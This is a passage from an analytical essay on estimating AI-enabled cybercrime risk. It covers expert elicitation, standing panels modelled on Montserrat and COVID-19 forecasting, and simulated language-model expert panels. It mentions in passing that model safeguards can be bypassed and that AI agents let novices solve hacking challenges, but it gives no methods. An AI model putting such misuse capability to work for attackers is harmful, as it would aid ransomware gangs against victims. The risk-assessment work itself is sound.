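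If researchers replace the test, they have to consult the experts again, because the experts' estimates refer to particular tasks. For the ransomware model, each expert would have to make another 50 estimates per round. Researchers could try to avoid this by running a set of older models on both tests and working out which scores correspond. They would then match a score on the new test to an estimate the experts had already given. But this works only in the range where the old test still separates models, because there are no earlier estimates to match above its ceiling.

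The organisers could also start with much harder tasks. When the pilot came out in March 2025, the best models reliably solved only the Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team about half an hour or less, while the hardest task had taken almost 25 hours. That gap lasted 11 months. A test with even harder tasks might last longer, but the experts would have to imagine models far beyond any they had used, and they already disagreed most about quantities at the top of the scale.

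A broader measure of capability might last longer than any single test. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues plan to explore statistical models that combine several benchmarks into one abstract score. Researchers could then add new tests as old ones became saturated, much as Epoch AI does with its index. But experts would have to picture what a model with a score of, say, 160 could do for a ransomware gang, which is much harder than reasoning about a specific hacking task.

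### When attackers and defenders change

Even a perfect test would not keep the estimates valid forever, because the relation between a score and the resulting damage can also change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges this. Ransom payments fluctuate widely from year to year. The gang Cl0p used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it, so a model with an encryption step describes its attacks less well. The paper concludes that researchers will constantly have to update such models and eventually replace them. The methodology paper justifies its preference for familiar kinds of attack because it looks only at the next 12 months.

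Recent work at the research institute RAND suggests how quickly one assumption can go out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe an earlier experiment in which AI help gave people no statistically significant benefit on hacking challenges, and participants almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers later gave the same challenges to Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models work through a task on their own. It solved every one in under an hour with little guidance.

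A capability-conditional estimate would partly allow for this, since the newer models also score higher on Cybench. But Group B in the pilot gave low estimates partly because few people could use a model effectively. That reason becomes much weaker, at every level of the test, once an agent can do most of the work itself, so an expert who answered in March 2025 might now give a higher estimate for the same task.

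Better defences would instead make the estimates too high. The SaferAI models include the defences companies have today but not how defenders might respond to AI, for example by using it to find and fix flaws first. The researchers reply that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders and that they could extend their models later. But attackers may not be faster with every release. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. If such programmes give defenders a head start with the newest models, a model with the same test score could do less damage than the experts expected.

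The researchers also assumed that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities, because even the best models' safeguards could still be bypassed. They suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets access. In the invented example above, the stronger model adds $130 million to the $20 million of damage expected without AI. If safeguards halved that addition, the total would fall from $150 million to $85 million, back under the regulator's limit, with no change in the score. The experts would not need to revise their other answers, but someone would have to estimate the new factor for each model and update it whenever attackers found a way around the safeguards.

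Real attacks could eventually show whether a mapping still holds. According to the methodology paper, one of the ransomware models predicts that each gang will carry out attacks combining theft and encryption much more often once AI saturates BountyBench. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for companies that monitor cybercrime to notice. But they note that AI capabilities and crime are both constantly changing, so it would be hard to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of capability.

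## Can a standing panel keep up?

Most expert studies of AI start by recruiting a new group, and the answers are old by the time they are published. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi study led from MIT, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk from September to November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

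The team published these results in June 2026, more than six months after the last round. OpenAI replaced its top model four times in between. Some answers may have been even older, because the organisers pre-filled each questionnaire with the expert's earlier answers. An expert who changed nothing after September contributed estimates about nine months old.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, took longer. The researchers surveyed 166 experts between mid-September and mid-October 2024, alongside a public consultation that had begun in August 2024, and published the results in August 2025. The experts rated their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds, the points at which a developer should take extra precautions. This was closer to an opinion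 poll than to an elicitation, and the researchers call their findings a snapshot.

The delay matters more for some questions than for others. Most of the experts in the thresholds survey wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a model had crossed a threshold, and they probably still do. A five-year forecast may still hold after six months if the experts expected models to improve in the meantime. But an estimate of how much the best current model helps a criminal could be badly out of date by then.

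### What a standing panel saves

A standing panel is a group of experts that organisers keep in place and question repeatedly. The organisers recruit members, agree contracts and explain the method once, and afterwards only have to replace people who leave, which removes a slow part of the work. Of the 826 invitations the Delphi team could track, 163 led to a completed survey, or about one in five. The rate in SaferAI's ransomware study was similar.

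Suppose setting up a study takes *s* weeks and each round of questions takes *r* weeks. Separate studies of *n* models take *n*(*s* + *r*) weeks, while a standing panel, which is set up only once, takes *s* + *nr*. With invented values of eight weeks for *s* and three for *r*, six separate studies would take 66 weeks and a standing panel would take 26. More importantly, the wait for an answer about each new model after the first would fall from eleven weeks to three.

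The experts still have to read the new evidence, and the organisers still have to combine and check the answers, so *r* doesn't shrink much. The main question is whether experts who answer quickly and often also answer well. Volcanologists and epidemiologists have tried answering this way about hazards that changed while they were forecasting them.

### Six-monthly forecasts on Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in July 1995 and killed nineteen people in June 1997. That December, a panel of scientists made the first comprehensive assessment of the risk to residents. A Scientific Advisory Committee appointed by the UK government took over in 2003. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) describes 17 years of these assessments. *Structured elicitation at Piton de la Fournaise volcano* (Tadini et al., 2022) calls Montserrat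 the classic example of successful elicitation during a volcanic crisis.

The committee usually met every six months. The members looked at the latest data from the island's volcano observatory and estimated the probability of events such as a large explosion or a collapse of the lava dome, typically over the next 12 months. The committee weighted each expert's judgments by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already knew. A Monte Carlo simulation then turned the probabilities into risks of death for people in different parts of the island. The committee published its results within a few weeks, in a summary of four or five pages and a much longer technical report.

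The committee used the same method to calculate risk from 1997 onwards. Aspinall and Wadge argue that changing the method in the middle of a crisis could make the risk appear to jump, which would confuse the public and make officials doubt the advice. Keeping the same method also saved time, since nobody had to design a new study for each meeting. The members found elicitation stimulating but burdensome, so they limited themselves to between 10 and 30 scenarios.

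The committee met on a schedule but also followed a trigger rule. Each assessment was valid only until the next "significant event", which changed the conditions under which the experts had given their probabilities. The scientists then had to update the assessment without waiting for the next meeting. Between assessments, the observatory advised the authorities day to day and recommended changes to the official hazard level, so the committee didn't have to respond to every tremor.

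*Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), a set of summer school slides, also shows a way to update a probability between meetings. A Bayesian belief network links possible observations to possible causes, so a computer can recalculate the probabilities when someone enters new data. In Aspinall's example, the chance that the eruption would restart rose from 23% to 42% after he entered high gas output and swelling deep underground. Adding a certain type of earthquake raised it to 63%. This resembles a capability-conditional estimate, with observations of the volcano in place of a test score.

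The committee also checked its forecasts against what happened. Aspinall counted 84 of 110 forecasts that did better than an uninformed baseline, including 61 of the 75 about threats to life. (61 of 75 is 81%, although both his slides and the later chapter give 83%.) Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the size they allowed for.

This is a good record, but the test was lenient. A forecaster beats a 50% baseline by giving 60% to an event that then happens, but this doesn't show that events given 60% happen 60% of the time. The scientists also scored their own forecasts. On the practical benefit, Aspinall and Wadge say that nobody had died in the eruption since June 1997, but they can link few, if any, of the authorities' decisions directly to specific advice from the committee.

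The experts on Montserrat had an advantage that an AI panel would lack. The volcano went through five episodes of dome growth, so they could apply what they learned from one to the next. They also found out within a year whether most of their forecasts had been right.

### Weekly forecasts of COVID-19

A new epidemic is a closer comparison, because it grows exponentially and has no earlier episodes to learn from. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed specialists in infectious disease modelling weekly for 13 weeks, from February to May 2020. Of the 72 people they approached, 41 took part at least once, and 15 to 22 answered each week. The experts received four to seven questions on Monday and had to reply by the end of Tuesday. The organisers averaged the answers with equal weights and published a report each week.

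The experts' long-range forecasts were the most useful. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, they gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. The total reached about 337,000. A computer model that the federal government used in late March predicted 81,000. The panel's median estimates were still too low, but its intervals included the true figure in all five surveys that asked about deaths.

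In the first four surveys, the panel's median forecast of reported cases at the end of the same week was 51% too low on average. Over the remaining nine, the average error was 2.5%. McAndrew and Reich note that accuracy improved after 9 March, when they began sending the experts feedback. The feedback may well have helped, but the spread of the virus also slowed that spring, which made case counts easier to predict.

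The small average also hides large errors. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, looked up what the panel had published at the time. In the fifth survey, the experts' 80% interval for cases by 22 March ran from about 7,000 to 24,000, but the count was 33,404. Their interval for 29 March ended at 81,500, but the count was 139,061, which was higher than 15 of the 18 experts had considered possible. Overestimates in other weeks must have cancelled much of this error in the average.

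McAndrew and Reich report that their wider 90% intervals contained the true count in all 13 weeks, and they suggest the intervals may have been too wide. Thirteen weeks are too few to tell, because if the weeks were independent, a perfectly calibrated panel's intervals would contain the true count in all 13 about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25).

McAndrew and Reich tried giving more weight to experts who had done well, but this did not significantly improve the forecasts, because the experts who did well in one survey often did not in the next. The simple average was more consistent than any regular participant. An AI panel that plans to pick out its best members after a few rounds may have the same problem.

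A two-day deadline is also hard to sustain. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19* describes monthly surveys run in the first half of 2021. Participants had about twelve days to answer each survey and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked during that time.

### The monthly AI panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known standing panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

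The surveys opened every 39 days on average between Wave 2, on 18 August 2025, and Wave 9, on 19 May 2026. Participants had four weeks to answer Wave 2, and the institute published the results eight weeks after it closed. That total of 12 weeks is longer than the typical interval between OpenAI's top models. Some of the delay may have been a start-up problem, since the institute was preparing its first public reports that autumn.

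Each wave also covers a different subject, such as robotics, the economy or security. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* says that Wave 8 was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1, which the panel had answered in the summer of 2025. A particular estimate may therefore go most of a year without an update, even though the panel meets almost every month. This suits an institute that wants to survey opinion on many subjects, but a regulator who wants to know whether a new model has changed the risk would have to ask the same few questions each time, as the organisers did on Montserrat and during the pandemic.

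| Panel | How often it answered | How quickly results appeared | When it repeated a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montserrat committee | Usually every six months, and after significant events | Within a few weeks of the meeting | Repeated assessments with the same method |
| COVID-19 modellers | Every week for 13 weeks | In a report each week | Every week, for reported cases |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Every 39 days on average, from Wave 2 to Wave 9 | Eight weeks after closing, for Wave 2 | First in Wave 8 |

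Even a frequently surveyed panel's forecasts can quickly become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, which closed on 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't settle the question, because both models had already been released, but many of the experts would surely have wanted to consider it.

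Most of the panel's forecasts concern 2030 or later, so its accuracy is largely unknown, but early signs suggest that experts expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. That finding seems to come from a previous forecasting tournament, not this panel. But the institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

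In an early wave, only 23% of the panel's experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, has already declared its hardest tier saturated. A single result can't show how well calibrated the panel is, but this one fits the pattern of the early COVID-19 surveys, in which epidemiologists also underestimated rapid growth, though they saw their mistake within a week.

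Wave 9 included some forecasts that will be easier to check. The experts predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $31 billion in 2026 if AI progress was rapid through 2030, and $25 billion if it was slow. For 2031, they predicted $70 billion and $46 billion. These are conditional estimates, so they don't lapse when a developer releases a new model. But the rapid scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and the slow one describes a capable assistant. These scenarios are too broad to help anyone decide whether GPT-6.2 Astra is riskier than GPT-6 Astra.

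### Drop-out, fatigue and anchoring

Surveying a panel more often gives experts more chances to drop out. In the MIT-led Delphi, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. If a monthly panel lost members at the same rate, about 11% per round, only about a quarter would remain after a year. Some experts also stop partway through a questionnaire. In the thresholds survey, about 160 experts answered each part of the first question, and about 113 answered each part of the last.

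Drop-out can also make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose five experts put a risk at 20% and five put it at 60%, so the average is 40%. If two of the first group leave, the average rises to 45% although nobody has changed their mind. The organisers can avoid this by comparing only people who answered both times, but researchers have rarely had the data to do so. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that went back to respondents from 2016, and its authors believed that no earlier study forecasting AI progress had resurveyed the same people.

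Organisers have tried several ways to keep experts on a panel. McAndrew and Reich publicly listed the name and affiliation of anyone who completed two surveys, but kept individual answers anonymous. They also let experts miss weeks, which kept the surveys going but meant that the group changed over time. Many of the experts in the Delphi became co-authors of the paper. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a newer idea, Real-Time AI Delphi, which uses generative AI to support the process and might shorten studies and reduce drop-out.

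The simplest remedy is to ask experts fewer questions. The Montserrat committee restricted its scenarios, and the COVID-19 surveys had a median of six questions. Saeri and colleagues didn't divide their 24 risks more finely because that would have been too much work for a three-round study. By contrast, asking SaferAI's ransomware questions once for each top OpenAI model would require more than 1,200 numbers a year from each expert, not counting other developers' models.

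The Delphi's pre-filled answers spared returning experts from entering everything again, but also gave them numbers to anchor on. Someone who would have answered 30% from scratch might see an earlier 15% and move only to 20%. The Delphi could not measure this effect because every returning expert saw the pre-filled answers. An organiser could test for it by hiding the earlier answers from a random half of the panel. An easier precaution would be to collect a fresh estimate first, then show the old one and ask the expert to explain any difference.

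Whole panels can also anchor on their early assumptions. The fixed method on Montserrat made assessments comparable, but it could also have preserved a mistaken assumption for years. The experts there could at least watch the volcano to check whether their scenarios still covered its behavior. A panel on AI that always asked about criminals using a chatbot might not notice that AI agents had started to carry out attacks without a criminal's help.

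### Conflicts of interest and unreleased models

The people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that built it. They may own shares in it, and their colleagues' work depends on the model's release. Schuett and colleagues found broad agreement among their experts that conflicts of interest could influence how thresholds are set and evaluated, and that companies might underestimate risks to stay below them.

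Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their experts may have worked for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI. They collected answers anonymously, reported only combined results, and kept anyone with a competing interest out of the design and analysis. Anonymity protects employees who give answers their employers would dislike, but it doesn't stop others from giving answers that suit their employers. It also prevents readers from checking whether experts with a competing interest answered differently from the rest.

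The panel would lose some of its best-informed members if it excluded employees altogether. In the first three waves of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, industry experts made much the same forecasts as economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. That is mildly reassuring, but the questions concerned AI in general. An employee has nothing to lose by forecasting electricity use in 2030, whereas a high estimate of the damage from next month's model could delay its launch. For release decisions, it would be safer for employees to explain the evidence and answer questions while others make the estimates. SSHAC studies already separate these roles.

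Members of a standing panel can also become too close to the people they advise. If the sponsor pays them every month and decides whether to renew their contracts, they may hesitate to give unwelcome estimates. Fixed terms would help, though replacing members regularly would bring back some of the recruiting that a standing panel avoids. On Montserrat, the government appointed the committee and the observatory supplied the data, so the experts did not depend on a company whose product they were judging.

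Outside experts usually can't see a model before its release, so they have to guess what it can do from what the company says and does. In Wave 9, some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had already reached a dangerous level of capability. This inference is reasonable but much weaker evidence than test results, because a company might also withhold a model for commercial reasons, or release a dangerous one.

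A panel could instead receive the developer's test results in confidence, much as the committee on Montserrat received the observatory's measurements. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could supply or check the results. The experts would have to sign confidentiality agreements, and the panel could publish its full reasons only after the launch. A company that controlled which results the panel saw could also influence the estimate, even if no expert had a conflict of interest.

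### An illustrative schedule

The following invented schedule illustrates one way to combine the approaches above. It consists of a slow base study, a short check before each release, and a rule for when to reopen the base study.

The base study takes 12 months and stops accepting new evidence after nine. Forty experts produce capability-conditional estimates for a few kinds of harm, such as the ransomware attacks in SaferAI's study, and write down their main reasons. An independent panel reviews the work throughout. When the study ends, the experts stay on as a standing panel.

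The 40 experts rotate, with 15 taking part in each release check. The developer provides its test results, the planned price and the terms of access about four weeks before launch.

| Working days | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Two staff members compile the evidence and compare it with the base study |
| 5–6 | The experts answer about six questions privately |
| 7 | The experts discuss their differences in a video call |
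| 8–9 | The experts give their final answers privately |
| 10–12 | Staff combine the answers, and two independent reviewers comment |
| 13–15 | Staff reply to the reviewers and send the result to the regulator |

The check takes three weeks. It uses the NRC's six factors for judging whether a seismic study is out of date, adapted as follows.

| Seismic factor | Question about a new AI model |
|---|---|
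| Data, models and methods | What do the test results, recent incidents and the price add to the evidence? |
| Inputs | Would they change any estimate, such as the number of gangs? |
| Hazard results | How much does the expected damage change? |
| Technical bases | Do the experts' original reasons still hold? |
| Design basis | Did the developer design its safeguards for a model this capable? |
| Risk | Does the expected damage exceed the regulator's limit? |

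The panel reopens the affected part of the base study if any of these conditions applies:

1. The model scores above the highest level that the experts considered.
2. The expected damage exceeds the regulator's limit, or has at least doubled since the base study.
3. At least five of the 15 experts say that one of the main reasons no longer holds.
4. Someone reports a serious attack of a kind that the base study left out.
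5. Twelve months have passed since the last full review.

The fourth condition can also apply between releases, like the "significant event" on Montserrat. The regulator, not the developer, decides whether a condition applies, because a delay would hurt the developer.

The invented ransomware estimates from the section on capability-conditional estimates, where the limit was $100 million a year, can illustrate this. The base study ends in month 12, when the best model can solve task 2 and the expected damage is $32 million. In month 14, a developer releases a model with the same score at the same price, and the check changes nothing. In month 16, another model has the same score but costs a quarter as much. The experts raise their estimate of the number of gangs from 110 to 140, which brings the expected damage to about $40 million, still below the limit. The staff record the change and do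 not reopen the base study.

In month 18, a developer plans to release a model that can solve task 4. The existing estimate for that level is $150 million, so the second condition applies. The panel reopens the relevant estimates in a 3.5-month elicitation and finishes in the middle of month 21, but the next model is due in month 20. The regulator needs a rule for the period before the experts finish, such as allowing a release only to vetted customers.

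At the median intervals given earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together release about 14 top models a year. If 15 experts checked each model, each of the 40 members would take part about five times a year, which seems manageable. The staff would be busy for 42 weeks a year with the checks alone, and they would need a second team whenever two companies launched in the same month.

The trigger rule also has to limit false alarms. If each check had a 10% chance of reopening the base study unnecessarily, the chance of at least one false alarm in 14 checks would be 77%. At 2% per check, that chance would fall to 25%, but a rule that strict would be more likely to miss a real change. Since experts have tended to underestimate rapid growth, a sponsor should probably accept some false alarms.

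Real changes may come too quickly for this schedule anyway. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra launched 75 days apart. If each had triggered a 3.5-month revision, GPT-6.2 Astra would have arrived about a month before the experts finished revising their estimates for GPT-6 Astra. They could have added the new model and finished later, or completed an estimate for a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

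## Can language models replace the human panel?

Much of the delay in an elicitation comes from finding experts and waiting for their answers, so some researchers have tried simulated panels, in which instances of a language model play the experts. For *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany put SaferAI's ransomware questions to five instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The panel completed two rounds in 11 minutes, compared with weeks or months for human experts, and cost about $11.

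### How a simulated panel works

Lorenz and Fritz write five personas, each describing an expert's job, background and way of thinking. The cybersecurity panel has a network defense specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. All five run on the same language model and receive the same question and evidence.

The instances then answer alone and revise, as in any Delphi study. Between rounds, another instance acts as mediator and writes an anonymous summary of the spread of estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of disagreement. The final result is the average of the last round's estimates.

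The organisers control what each instance remembers. If they start a new conversation for every question, a panellist can't anchor on its earlier answers, as human experts might have done with the pre-filled questionnaires in the MIT-led Delphi. But its answers to related questions may then be inconsistent. The organisers can also remove one piece of evidence and run the panel again to see how much it mattered. Human experts would get tired of this and would still remember the removed evidence.

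A simulated panel would save at most five of the 15 working days in the release check outlined earlier, because staff work and review take the other ten. It would save much more time in a study as demanding as SaferAI's.

### Tests against known benchmark results

Nobody knows the true chance that a gang will succeed with a model's help, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels on numbers they could check. They took the published scores of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panels to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. They hid 73 scores in total, with 30 from BountyBench, 20 from Cybench and 23 from CyberGym.

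The test used GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The correlation between estimated and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error ranged from 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

Memory of the Cybench scores doesn't seem to explain the results, even though an early version of that benchmark came out before the models' training data ended. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the scores without any context, the average error rose from 4.5 to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 13.4 for Opus 4.1. Errors were only slightly larger for agents whose results appeared after each model's training cutoff.

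The panels' judgments depended heavily on information identifying the agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the agents' names and descriptions and showed only numbers, the correlation on Cybench fell to around zero. It fell less on BountyBench, because each agent has three scores there and the two visible ones give some clue to the third.

One panellist's reasoning shows how the names helped. It judged GPT-4o to be weaker than two Claude models that had scored 60% and 38%, but stronger than o3-mini, which had scored 22.5%, and so put it at around 30%. (SaferAI gives GPT-4o's Cybench score as 12.5%, so this particular answer seems to have been well off.)

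That approach works best when the hidden agent's score falls between known scores. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent had outscored all the agents shown to the panel. Every new frontier model is in this position, so the panels would probably be less accurate for a regulator assessing a new release than the average errors above suggest.

The panels were also overconfident. Their stated ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Lorenz and Fritz wrote that elicitation is reliable only if such ranges contain the true value about as often as their stated confidence level implies. In the revised version, they still say the method passes the necessary tests, but they concede that the spread of estimates only partly tracks the real uncertainty.

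These tests used a single round, without the mediator or any revision. They show that a model can often estimate a benchmark score well from similar scores, but they don't show whether the simulated discussion improves the answer.

### Comparisons with three human studies

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human elicitations with simulated panels. The first was the cybercrime pilot, which had two groups of experts. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6.

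If GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of Group A's on average, they must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B's. They were closer to those of the group that expected AI to help attackers more, so a regulator who used only this panel might never have learned of Group B's doubts. Opus 4.1's estimates were higher still, and differed from Group A's by 12.8 points on average.

The second comparison used SaferAI's ransomware study, which Fritz also co-authored. The simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not always on quantities. The table shows the median final estimates for an AI model that can solve the hardest task the experts considered.

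| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. Using Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5.1 would therefore raise the estimate almost nineteenfold. The same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, appear in both simulated panels' written reasons, so those reasons don't explain the gap.

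A question about ransom payments caused a different problem. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five panellists in each simulated panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing (30% of $550,000). The risk model's question was in fact about the average over all successful attacks, so the wording was at fault.

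The discussion then made the Opus 4.1 panel worse. The one panellist that had started from $550,000 had estimated $575,000 for the weakest AI model, but it cut this to $275,000 after reading in the mediator's summary that one expert was notably higher than the rest. It gave no better reason for the change than being an outlier. The lone dissenter on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had read the question differently.

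When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten simulated panellists gave initial estimates within 6% of $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz cite this as an advantage of simulated panels, because they could find the ambiguity, fix it and rerun the panel without reconvening anyone. But they also had human answers to compare with, which a regulator using only a simulated panel would lack. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the mistake appeared only in the model's longer reasoning traces, not in the written reasons.

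The third comparison was with a 2019 study by Bamber and colleagues, in which 22 experts estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under the higher of two warming scenarios, both simulated panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human median, while Opus 4.1's was close to it. The study predates both models' training cutoffs, so its results may have been in their training data, but the models didn't reproduce them.

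Lorenz and Fritz also used this study to test how a simulated panel responds to new evidence. They added post-2018 measurements to the briefing and ran the GPT-5.1 panel again. Its medians fell by 11 to 28%. The estimate for 2300 under high warming dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimetres.

Lowering the forecast makes sense, since the new measurements showed the ice sheets losing ice at close to their 2000–2010 rate. But the three measured differences from that trend were only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres each, smaller than their margins of error. A few years of such data are weak grounds for lowering a forecast for 2300 by a fifth. Lorenz and Fritz claim only that a simulated panel can take in new evidence quickly, not that the size of the change was right.

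### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI had already used simulated experts to fill in eight of its nine cybercrime models, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and had each one break the benchmark task into steps, consider how an AI model that could solve the task might help an attacker, and give an estimate with a range. They used one round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. A cybersecurity expert then checked the results for implausible values.

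For the ransomware model, the researchers could compare the simulated experts with the nine human ones. On probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, they were often lower, by as much as 70%.

The risk model multiplies quantities together, so errors in them compound. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were each half the human figure, the estimated yearly loss would be one eighth as large. In some of SaferAI's results, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. The researchers suspect that the simulated experts systematically underestimate the risk.

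Lorenz and Fritz found the opposite with Opus 4.1, which estimated far more gangs and attempts than the human experts. Sonnet 4.5 comes from the same developer, but the two teams used different prompts and procedures. A regulator therefore can't correct for the bias by raising or lowering every simulated estimate.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. As AI capability increased, the human experts allowed for more extreme losses, which is reasonable for models nobody has seen yet. The simulated experts showed no such pattern.

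Their narrow ranges may partly explain why the estimated risk fell in two of the nine models, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, when attackers gained access to the AI of the time. Part of the reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But they also replaced lopsided no-AI ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the average. For example, a 90% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $20 million give an expected loss of $2.9 million. If an estimator gives a narrow range around $1 million instead, the expected loss falls by almost two thirds, even though the most likely loss is still $1 million.

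Some simulated estimates were also inconsistent. The researchers told the estimator that an AI model able to solve a hard task could also solve all the easier ones, but its estimates were sometimes lower for models that could solve harder tasks. The researchers suggest that the estimator may have ranked the tasks by difficulty more accurately than they had. They also note that the human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising numbers.

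SaferAI's researchers call the comparison tentatively promising and ask for more validation. They expect simulated experts to improve as language models do, and argue that simulated experts only need to match human forecasters to be useful, because they are much faster and cheaper. This argument is fair for probabilities, where simulated experts already come close to human forecasters, but weaker for quantities, because extra estimates from the same model would probably have the same bias.

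### How well do language models forecast?

Forecasting tournaments offer a broader test, since their questions eventually have known answers. Early results were poor. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in one tournament, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question. Later, a group of twelve language models did about as well as a crowd of 925 people over three months.

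The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with people on a regularly updated set of questions. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. According to *Foresight Arena*, the best models of 2024 scored about 0.122 when they could see a crowd's forecast for some questions and 0.136 when they could not. The general public scored 0.121 and superforecasters 0.096.

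Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a projection that language models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The projection extends a straight line through past scores. Even if it proves right, the result may not carry over to risk questions, because most are vaguer than tournament questions and many concern events years away.

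Other results are less encouraging. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, in which frontier models were systematically overconfident. Most did worse than a forecaster who answered every question with the overall frequency of such events as the probability. The overconfidence fits the narrow ranges in the hacking tests.

### Five copies of the same expert

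Averaging several estimates helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose each estimate has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of *k* estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*].

The average of five independent experts' estimates (ρ = 0) has a variance of 0.2σ². If ρ is 0.8, the variance is 0.84σ², about the same as with 1.2 independent experts. Adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.8σ².

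Nobody has measured ρ for a simulated panel on real risk questions, but personas seem to create little diversity. In the ransomware comparison, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the differences between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but those between models hardly changed, at 4.4. The panellists had moved towards their own panel's average, which differed between the two models.

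Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models. Someone who saw only the final round might mistake a half-point difference for a strong consensus among five experts. The twelve-model group that matched the human crowd was more diverse than five personas on one model.

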